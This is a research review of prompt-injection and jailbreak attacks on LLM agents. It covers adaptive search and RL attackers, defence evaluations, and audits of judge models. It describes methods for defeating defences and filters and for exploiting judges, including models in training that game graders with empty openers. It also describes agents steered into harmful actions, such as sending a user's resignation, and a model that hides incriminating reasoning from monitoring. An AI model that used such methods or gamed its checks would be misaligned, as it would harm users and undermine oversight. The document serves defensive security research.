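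### Results by defence and model

Against RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. The reinforcement-learning attack also succeeded every time against circuit breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's goal was to switch the target model from one classification task to another. Under attack, the target did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

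Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the simulated office and travel environment that Hofer and colleagues also used. The table compares the search attack with a fixed attack template that comes with AgentDojo, on two of the four models they tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
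|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so it isn't in the table. The template worked on it 5% of the time, and the search worked 96% of the time.

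The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who tested with it on that model would have given any defence a perfect score. Tests that stop after one attempt can mislead in the same way. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let attackers read a target's replies and adjust their attacks over several rounds. In the first round alone, attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time.

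The choice of model also affects the headline result. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack's success rate stayed below 90% against every defence, though Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would raise it. They conclude that prompting defences don't make a model more robust. That fits the figures for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting. Some of that difference may be luck, because results vary a lot between runs of the search and each case got only one run, but it is still large for 80 cases.

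Most successful searches used far fewer queries than the limit of 800. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defence and 110 with MELON. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of users' tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks that much legitimate content will stop some attacks too, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their limited robustness if developers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

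### Feedback from a filter

The search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the detector's confidence and verdict as feedback. Model Armor is proprietary, so outsiders can't run a copy of it, and they see only what Google's service returns.

Nasr and colleagues didn't run the attack without the confidence score, so it isn't clear how much the score helped. The human contestants' results suggest that an attacker can succeed without it. Nobody told the contestants that a detector might be present, and the description of their interface doesn't mention a confidence score, yet they produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

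### Knowledge of the defence

MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tools' output. If the agent makes one of the same tool calls in both runs, MELON flags an attack, on the assumption that the instruction came from the tools' output. This works best if attackers don't know about the second run.

The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the rate rose to 95%, so the informed attacker succeeded in most of the cases where the uninformed one had failed.

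Knowledge of a defence is therefore a form of access separate from feedback, and it can make the same feedback more useful. When an attempt fails, an attacker who knows nothing about MELON may conclude that the agent ignored the injection. An attacker who knows how MELON works can consider whether the second run caught it, and can design attempts around that check from the start.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender has to assume that the design will leak but may still keep a key secret, because a leaked key is easy to replace, while replacing a leaked design means building a new defence. MELON's design had also been published, so attackers could learn it by reading the paper.

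### The case for the strongest attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should face the strongest attacker its testers can build, because real attackers "move second". They can study a defence after its release and adapt to it, which a fixed list of attacks can't do. Developers also often use known attacks to design or train a defence, and its success against similar attacks is then weak evidence that it will stop new ones. Researchers who defended image classifiers had already learned this, after variants of simple, known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences.

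The same argument applies to computing power. Cryptographers call a system secure when breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't meet that standard, so Nasr and colleagues see no reason to limit their attackers to a small amount of computation.

One objection to this kind of test is that the strongest attacker may be much stronger than anyone a product will face. Many real attackers use simpler methods, and a defence that fails the test may still stop most of them. But its developer can't claim that it is robust, which is the claim Nasr and colleagues set out to test.

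Tests of this kind can prove that a defence is breakable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is secure. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injections, reports a reinforcement-learning attack on several combinations of models and defences. For most of them, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero. This gave the attacker nothing to learn from, so the paper doesn't count its failure as evidence of robustness. A near-zero success rate is much stronger evidence of robustness if the attacker was making progress.

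### Humans and automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They describe the contestants' information and feedback as limited, although few outside attackers can watch an agent's reasoning and tool calls.

The contestants and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, for a collective human score of 100%. The search attack scored 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

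The collective score favours humans, because hundreds of people could work on a scenario while the search got one run. If each new run had a 30% chance of breaking a scenario that the first run had failed to break, ten more runs would break 97% of those scenarios. The comparison with the best individual is fairer, but the scores differed by only about two scenarios. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than others.

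The success rate per submission is even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so someone who had found a working attack had a reason to submit many trimmed versions of it, which could raise the success rate. The published breakdown also lists 0.0% for a few pairings of model and defence, which may mean that nobody broke them or that successes were rare enough to round to zero.

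*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, they had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is a concern if an attacker can keep trying, since 150 independent attempts at 0.5% each have a 53% chance of at least one success. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

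These contestants saw the whole conversation up to the injection, the exact action they had to cause, and the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues note that real attackers would usually see less, and they treat the results as an upper bound on what a single injection can do.

By July 2026, an automated attacker had overtaken humans on scenarios from this competition. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without querying the target, and better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

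### Which change broke the defences?

The study by Nasr and colleagues can't show how much feedback contributed to its results, because its attacks differed from the original tests of the 12 defences in more than feedback. They also used a different method and much more computing power, and in some cases the attacker knew more about the defence. The MELON test is the exception, because it changed only the attacker's knowledge. Several experiments from 2026 separate the other factors.

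Hofer and colleagues tested whether gradients help against agents. On Qwen3-4B, they replaced the gradient's suggestions for new tokens with random ones and kept the rest of the attack the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. TAP, a text-based search, reached 45% on the full set of cases, compared with 24% for the best gradient attack. This supports Nasr and colleagues' decision to rely mostly on text, although Geisler and colleagues had found gradients somewhat useful for jailbreaks.

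In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the choice of attacker model mattered more when TAP had to write a single injection that worked across many tasks. These injections succeeded 45.2% of the time with GPT-5 as the attacker and 10.7% with GPT-5-mini. When the attacker could write a separate injection for each task, the two models' success rates differed by only 8 points.

Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that made the same number of attempts in sequence and could revise its attack after seeing each result. The second attacker did better, and its lead grew with the number of queries. It also had tools for editing its drafts, which may account for part of the difference.

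Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether seeing the target's reasoning helps an attacker. Their attacker is a swarm of 16 agents that share notes and can look up one another's best attempts. The targets are agents using tools in 100 invented scenarios, and the attacker has to make them call an unrelated tool. The table shows the share of scenarios the attacker broke within 150 queries.

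| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, reasoning hidden | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, reasoning visible | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 32% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 8% | 13% |

Seeing the target's reasoning helped the attacker against all four targets, by 2 to 12 points. The smallest gains could be due to chance, and the report elsewhere gives 83% for what appears to be the same pairing as the 89% in the first row. The gain on Gemini 4 Argon is more convincing, because the attacker succeeded in eight scenarios, up from none. But against every target, switching to a stronger attacker helped more than showing the weaker one the target's reasoning.

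Feedback that carried over between scenarios also helped the attacker more than visible reasoning did. In one version of the test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the attacker had no stored strategies and saved none. In another, it could reuse strategies that had worked on earlier scenarios. Reuse raised the success rate from 9% to 39% when the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 65% to 95% when it was Gemini 4 Argon. Testers who reset the attacker before every case may therefore greatly underestimate attackers who can reuse what worked before.

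### Newer defences

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, retested seven of the 12 defences with six adaptive attacks that had no access to the target's internals. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

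These increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, and they may still be too high, because He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. The models' small size may help explain the smaller effect. Qwen3-4B completed only 62% of ordinary tasks without a defence, so it may sometimes try to follow an injection but get the tool call wrong.

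He and colleagues also found that a pass-or-fail reward can narrow the range of attacks. They trained an attacker that earned a reward only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. Its attacks clustered around two templates. Training a model to resist them raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. When the attacker also earned a reward for using strategies unlike its earlier ones, training on its attacks made the model more resistant to unseen attacks.

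For their own defence, He and colleagues train an agent to check, after each tool's output, whether its next action follows from the user's request. None of the six attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against it. The attacks were adaptive, and they assume an attacker who knows the defence, so this is much better evidence than a fixed list of attacks would give, though it covers only six attacks on small models.

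Adaptive tests can also change which of two defences looks better. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore an injection. One trains it to give the same output with and without the injection, and the other to have the same internal states just before it responds. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks on one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output method and 29.6% against the internal-state method. The order reversed with an attacker trained on each defended model, which succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output method and 37.0% against the internal-state method.

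Shah and colleagues also tested both methods against jailbreaks. The trained attacker succeeded almost every time on the undefended models but almost never on three of the five models trained with the internal-state method. Adaptive attacks therefore don't break every defence, at least with the methods and budgets researchers have tried.

### Frontier models in 2026

The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025, but not completely. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but those attacks were written for other models and not adapted to these. With its full budget of 320 queries and Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm broke 34% of scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon itself, at least 90% on the three older Gemini models, and 99% on each of three open-weight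 models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash).

These rates are higher than they would be in a real product because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models, and because the planted actions were mostly harmless, which gave the models less to flag as suspicious. They also tried a version of their attack on the 80 AgentDojo cases from the 2025 study, with GLM-5.3 as the attacker and Gemini 3.6 Flash behind its usual protections. This attack broke only six cases within 25 queries. The 2025 search attack had broken at least half of the cases within 13 queries on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

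Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. Replayed attacks from the human competition all failed, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so an attacker that uses different methods might do better.

Jailbreaks still work far more often. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to design whole attack programs, which could use the target's text and the probability that a judge assigned to its own verdict. That probability gives a finer score than pass or fail and requires no access to the target's internals. The resulting programs succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against GPT-5.1. On the two Llama models, the judge that guided the design also determined the success rate. A second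 evaluator, which grades replies from 0 to 1, gave averages of only 0.58 and 0.59, but these were still well above the best older method tested.

In *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised and combined 47 existing jailbreak methods, using full records of earlier attempts as well as scores. With ten queries per request, the resulting attacks succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% of them against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

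## Audits of the judges that score attacks

Ma and colleagues report success rates of 80 to 100%, as scored by a judge model. They used the same judge during development to choose which versions of each attack to keep. Most jailbreak studies use a judge for at least one of these purposes. Judges can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success (a false negative). A false positive scores the same as a real success, so an attacker that searches for high scores will mostly find false positives if they are easier to produce.

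### How attackers learn a judge's mistakes

This can happen even with a score computed by a formula. The attacker that Nasr and colleagues caught repeating a string was attacking a model trained with StruQ. The attacker's score measured only how predictable the chosen phrase was to the model. Repetition would probably raise that score on a model without StruQ too.

A judge model has more weaknesses to exploit than a formula, because unusual text can fool it just as it can fool the target. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on reasoning problems, with another model comparing each answer to a reference solution. The model being trained stopped solving the problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. In tests of other judges, GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as a correct answer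 up to 35% of the time.

A judge may have many such weaknesses, and an attacker in training will not find them all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which weakness a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the untrained model already produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose a model writes one empty phrase in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Over 1,000 answers, that phrase earns six undeserved rewards. A phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that the model writes in only 0.1% of its answers, earns about one. Training should therefore reinforce the first phrase sooner. In all 12 main runs where a model exploited its judge, the pattern with the highest product came first, whereas the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

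One judge scored 97.9% on a standard accuracy test and another scored 93.3%, but on hard problems models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. Accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to whether models optimised against a judge would exploit it. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only one available. Attackers face a similar situation when a target refuses nearly everything.

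These judges graded mathematics, and Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the models beforehand because no model exploited its judge within 300 training steps without them. Their results show which mistakes an attacker is likely to learn, but not how often attackers learn them in practice.

### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared judges with people on the output of real jailbreak attacks. The researchers used five methods to attack four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, with 100 requests from HarmBench: sending the same request repeatedly, GCG, PAIR, GCG-REINFORCE (the version of GCG that uses a judge's scores) and best-of-N. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in a request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most likely to be harmful.

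People labelled 6,642 of the replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 and counted a score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work in practice still counted as harmful if the reply was an attempt to comply.

Only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) were harmful, even by this fairly generous standard. The paper swaps the two percentages, giving 78% as the harmful share, but the counts fit its statement that higher ratings were rarer.

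The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges were right 57% of the time according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a caption. Changing the score at which a reply counts as harmful wouldn't have helped much. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

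These figures describe difficult cases, because every reply in the set had already passed StrongREJECT and the plain refusals that any judge can recognise were mostly missing. A judge that was right about 900 plain refusals and 55 of 100 harder replies would be 95.5% accurate overall. The audit therefore doesn't show that judges are close to guessing on everything an attack produces. But success rates depend on the flagged replies, and the judges did very badly on those.

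The audit labelled only flagged replies, so it also can't show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed. The same limit weakens the finding that replies became no more harmful as attacks progressed. An attack might improve by turning more refusals into harmful answers while the average harmfulness of flagged replies stayed about the same.

The paper is also inconsistent about PAIR. It first describes PAIR as refining prompts with feedback from a judge, then lists it among methods that work without such feedback. The first description is right, so the comparison between attacks that use a judge and attacks that don't is less clear-cut than it appears.

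### Ten thousand chances to be wrong

An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes without learning anything about them, simply by making many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and best-of-N collects 10,000 replies to a request from a model that never complies. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

A test of 100 requests would report success on about 63 of them. The judge could make only about one mistake per million judgments to bring that down to one. This assumes the mistakes are independent. If they clustered on a few requests, the test would report fewer successes.

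In one of the audit's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the rates were corrected for false positives.

### Correcting a reported rate

The correction multiplies an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. If an attack has a reported success rate of 90% but the judge's precision on its replies is 25%, the corrected rate is 22.5%. A second attack with a reported rate of 60% has a higher corrected rate, 42%, if the judge's precision on its replies is 70%.

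Precision depends on the target as well as the judge. If *r* is the share of attempts that really succeed, *s* the share of real successes that the judge flags, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

*Agentic Security* (2026) applies this formula to a testing program that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple keyword scorers like the program's flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of failures. The precision of such a scorer is 75% if half of all attempts succeed, but only 3% if one in 100 does. Applying a precision measured on a weak target to a strong one will therefore greatly overstate how often attacks on the strong target succeed.

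Multiplying by precision assumes that each case has only one positive verdict. When a case has several, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*, where *q* is the precision and *K* is the number of positives. At the audit's 22% precision, one positive gives a 22% chance of a real success, five give 71% and ten give 92%. The audit therefore recommends that testers collect several positives per request instead of stopping at the first. Multiplying by precision also understates the success of an attack that has many flagged replies to the same request, as best-of-N may.

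The formula for several positives assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads one kind of reply to a request, ten positives may all result from the same mistake. An attacker that optimises the judge's score is especially likely to trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so the number of positives from these attacks is weak evidence unless someone reads the replies.

In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues applied the formula after people had labelled replies that the judge had flagged. The correction lowered their success rates, especially on the model with circuit breakers. But their trained attacker still clearly beat the method it was built on, so optimising for an unreliable judge's scores had produced real improvement as well as false positives.

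Correcting for a judge's errors can also raise the measured success rate, because judges miss real successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people label 600 jailbreak attempts and found that the automated evaluator had marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. Those error rates would make a weak target look safer than it is, since a true success rate of 50% on single replies would appear as 39%. They would also make a strong target look less safe, since a true rate of 1% would appear as 3%.

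Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, tried to correct for both kinds of error. Their judge guides the attacker during a conversation and also decides whether it has succeeded. On 279 labelled conversations, the judge flagged 15 of 157 harmless ones and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones. If *a* is the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate, then

true rate = (reported rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

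Rahman and colleagues rounded the error rates up to 12% and 15% and applied the formula to a reported success rate of 70.6%. They give the result as about 70%, but the formula gives 80%.

Even 80% may be wrong, because the formula applies to single verdicts. An attack counts as successful if the judge finds a severe violation in any of up to eight replies, and the attacker can then retry. Rahman and colleagues put the rate of false "severe" verdicts at about 5%. If that rate applies to each reply, eight replies from a harmless target would give a 34% chance of a false success.

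They also argue that comparisons between attacks are safe because the same judge scores every method. But they kept the original GPT-4o judge for X-Teaming, the rival that came within 3.4 percentage points of their own method. Even a shared judge can favour one attack, because a judge's accuracy varies with the attack and the target, as the Coin Flip audit found.

### Why other studies find close agreement

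Many studies report that their judge agrees with people. Ma and colleagues had two people score 100 replies, and the judge agreed with one on 95% of them and with the other on 96%. The judge marked 47 replies as successes, while the two people marked 42 and 45. From these figures, the judge's precision works out to 89% by the first person's labels and 94% by the second's, far above the 22% in the Coin Flip audit.

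The sample included failed attacks, which raises overall agreement but can't explain the difference in precision. Several other factors might explain it. Ma and colleagues used a newer judge and counted only replies that scored 5 out of 5. Nearly half of their sampled replies were real successes, and none of their attacks made close to 10,000 attempts. Their targets were also stronger, and the audit had found replies from small models slightly harder to judge. Neither study separates the effects of these factors.

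The agreement was also measured on single replies, while the headline success rates allow ten queries per request. The judge wrongly passed 5 of 58 failed replies by one person's labels and 3 of 55 by the other's. If every failed reply independently had that chance of being passed, ten replies from a target that never complied would produce at least one false success 59% or 43% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, because judges seldom mistake a flat refusal for a success. Someone would have to read the replies behind each reported success to find out how many were false.

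Other high agreement figures need similar qualifications. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three experts on 98.3% of sampled replies, but it was chosen as the best of seven judges compared on those same labels. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that read the logs of AI agents agreed with people on 96 of 100 cases, and all four disagreements were false positives. The paper reports that a statistical test found no systematic bias (p = 0.125), but that is the lowest p-value the test can give with four disagreements, so it could not have detected a bias.

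*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested judges after removing explicit refusals. Of 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to 11 kinds of jailbreak, 73 counted as successes, meaning they gave a complete, relevant answer to the original question. In the table, recall is the share of real successes that a judge flags.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80% | 53% | 85% |
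| StrongREJECT, run on GPT-4o mini | 81% | 69% | 26% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| A method based on Llama Guard | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| JailMeter | 97% | 93% | 95% |

The method based on Llama Guard found none of the successes but was 78% accurate, because 78% of the replies were failures. Reporting only a judge's accuracy, or its agreement with people, can therefore hide the error that most affects the measured success rate.

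### Judging extracted evidence

Huang and colleagues propose a new method, JailMeter, which splits a reply into parts and selects those that help answer the original harmful question. Two further models grade the selection, one for relevance and one for conciseness, and JailMeter revises it until the combined grade stops improving. A final model then receives only the question and the selected evidence. This should help with replies that are long and cooperative but never answer the question, which are common when an attack has reworded the request so much that its meaning changed.

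The final model alone reached 71% precision. One round of selecting evidence raised that to 77%, and the full procedure raised it to 93%. All the parts run on GPT-4o mini, so the improvement doesn't come from a stronger model.

However, the jailbreaks in the test had not been optimised against JailMeter. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the evaluator, for example with text that misleads its evidence-selection steps. Lyu and colleagues' results are a reason to take this seriously, since models exploited the judge that was more accurate on a fixed test more than they exploited the less accurate one.

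### Adding or repairing judges

If one judge guides the search and another makes the final check, an attack that fools only the first will fail. This works to the extent that the two make different mistakes, but the Coin Flip audit suggests that judges share many mistakes. Three judges were right 51 to 59% of the time overall, but only 17 to 30% of the time on replies that the other judges all got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, their accuracy on those replies would have been about the same as overall.

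Combining judges has the same weakness. In the audit, the judges' average scores still had no clear relationship with human ratings, and for several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that taking a majority vote, or having a judge reason before its verdict, did not reliably protect against empty openers and sometimes made the problem worse.

Retraining the judge worked better in tests by Zhao and colleagues. They added 20,000 examples to the judge's training data, each an opening sentence with no answer, labelled as wrong. The retrained judges accepted almost none of ten empty replies that had been kept out of training. But an attacker can look for other mistakes. In each of four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one exploitable pattern, and the model in training exploited a different one.

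Testers can also drop requests that are hard to judge. The Coin Flip audit offers a set of 41 requests, but the judges still averaged only 70% accuracy on them. The researchers used the same labels to choose these requests and to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new replies may be lower. The smaller set may also leave out the harms that most need careful judgement.

### Checking outcomes with code and by hand

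Tests of agents can often use code instead of a judge to check the outcome, and an attacker can't fool code by sounding successful. But the code can contain mistakes, and Nasr and colleagues found cases in their human competition where AgentDojo's automatic check failed. They had people rule on contestants' appeals. Contestants had a reason to appeal only when the check scored their attack as a failure, so appeals were unlikely to reveal failed attacks that were scored as successes. Code also can't decide whether a written answer gives someone useful help with a crime.

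For written answers, people can read the replies that count as successes, as Nasr and colleagues did with their attacks. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) studied how social media posts can bias an AI system's later answers. Five of its authors reviewed 5,160 verdicts and corrected 301 before calculating the success rate. Most of the 301 were neutral answers that the judge had labelled as biased.

Most tests need far less reading than that, because the amount of reading depends more on the number of requests than on the number of attempts. If an attack makes 10,000 attempts on each of 100 requests, a reader can start with one flagged reply per request and read another only if the first is a false positive. To find false negatives, the reader also needs a separate sample of the replies that the judge marked as failures. That sample is worth the effort when a judge misses as many real jailbreaks as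 the evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which missed nearly a quarter overall and a third in biology.

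## Testing by developers and governments with inside access

A developer can show an automated attacker information that customers never see, such as the target's hidden reasoning or the scores from its filters, and can share the same information with outside testers it trusts. OpenAI and Anthropic both say this feedback helped them find flaws early, but they have published very little evidence of how much it helped.

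### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. An attacker could plant a prompt injection in any email, document or web page that the agent opens. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for injections that work.

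The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and all its actions. The attacker then revises the draft and runs the simulation again, usually several times, before committing to a final version.

OpenAI points out that this record contains more information than a single pass-or-fail result. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's reasoning, so its own attacker has a better chance than outsiders of finding a flaw first.

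A record of this kind should help most with long attacks. If an attack needs the agent to take 100 steps, and the agent has a 99% chance of following the attack at each step, the attack will succeed 37% of the time. An attacker that sees only pass or fail can't tell a failure at step 3 from one at step 97. The list of actions shows where the agent stopped following the attack, and the reasoning may show why. An outsider with an Atlas account can also watch the browser, so only the reasoning is exclusive to OpenAI's attacker.

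According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers only got a target to output a particular string or make a single wrong tool call. Its own attacker led agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and used strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In the example OpenAI published, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

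These claims rest on OpenAI's description and that one example. OpenAI gives no success rate and no results for an attacker that couldn't see the reasoning. The example is realistic, but sending an email is a short task, so it only weakly supports the claim about hundreds of steps. There is better evidence that the flaws were real, because OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users. Even so, the attacks might have succeeded more because of the reinforcement learning, the strength of the attacker model or the computing power than because of the visible reasoning.

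In the closest published comparison, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that visible reasoning raised their attacker's success rate by 2 to 12 percentage points. Their attacks needed only one tool call, though, and visible reasoning may help more in longer attacks.

Seeing the target's reasoning may also help an attacker less with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, says that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its reasoning shows and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI treats this as a problem for monitoring, but an attacker that reads the reasoning for clues relies on the same text.

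### From a simulator to a live system

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described seven months after the Atlas attacker, also tests draft attacks on a copy of its target. Wallace and colleagues say it sometimes gets the full record of the target's run and often the token likelihoods, but they don't report separate results for these cases.

GPT-Red learned to use its access systematically. In one case, to extract a secret four-digit PIN from a target, it narrowed the possibilities by asking questions that split the remaining numbers into groups. The halving search described earlier works on the same principle.

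An attack that works in a simulator may fail on the real system if the two differ. Wallace and colleagues tested this on an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation of it, where it could send messages and watch the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

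This is good evidence, though from a single product, that attacks developed with rich feedback can work where the attacker gets less feedback. An outsider could use the same approach only with a similarly accurate simulation.

In the comparison with human attackers described earlier, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the humans broke it in 13%. Feedback explains only part of that gap, because GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both could test their drafts.

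In another test, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red had the same tools and tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. Both could apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. Two attackers with the same access can thus get very different results, so a developer that describes only an attacker's access leaves out much of what determines its results.

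### Government testers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes inside access given to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

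The testers could see the filters' scores in real time. If a filter blocked two versions of a request, the scores showed which one it had rated more suspicious, which testers couldn't have learned from the block decisions alone. Anthropic says seeing the scores let testers refine their strategies and explore in a more targeted way.

Anthropic also provided versions of its models with levels of protection ranging from none to full. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences. As in Xu and colleagues' example of the hidden sequence, solving the parts one at a time should take far fewer attempts than solving them all at once. The saving is probably smaller than in that example because the parts affect each other. For example, disguising a request to get it past a filter can make the model misunderstand it.

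Some of the models were "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says these let testers score harmful outputs precisely and measure capabilities. They mainly improve the final check, because testers can compare the protected model's jailbroken reply with what the model would have written without safeguards. This helps them recognise attacks that get past the safeguards but produce useless answers. Judges that see only the jailbroken reply often miss that the answer is useless.

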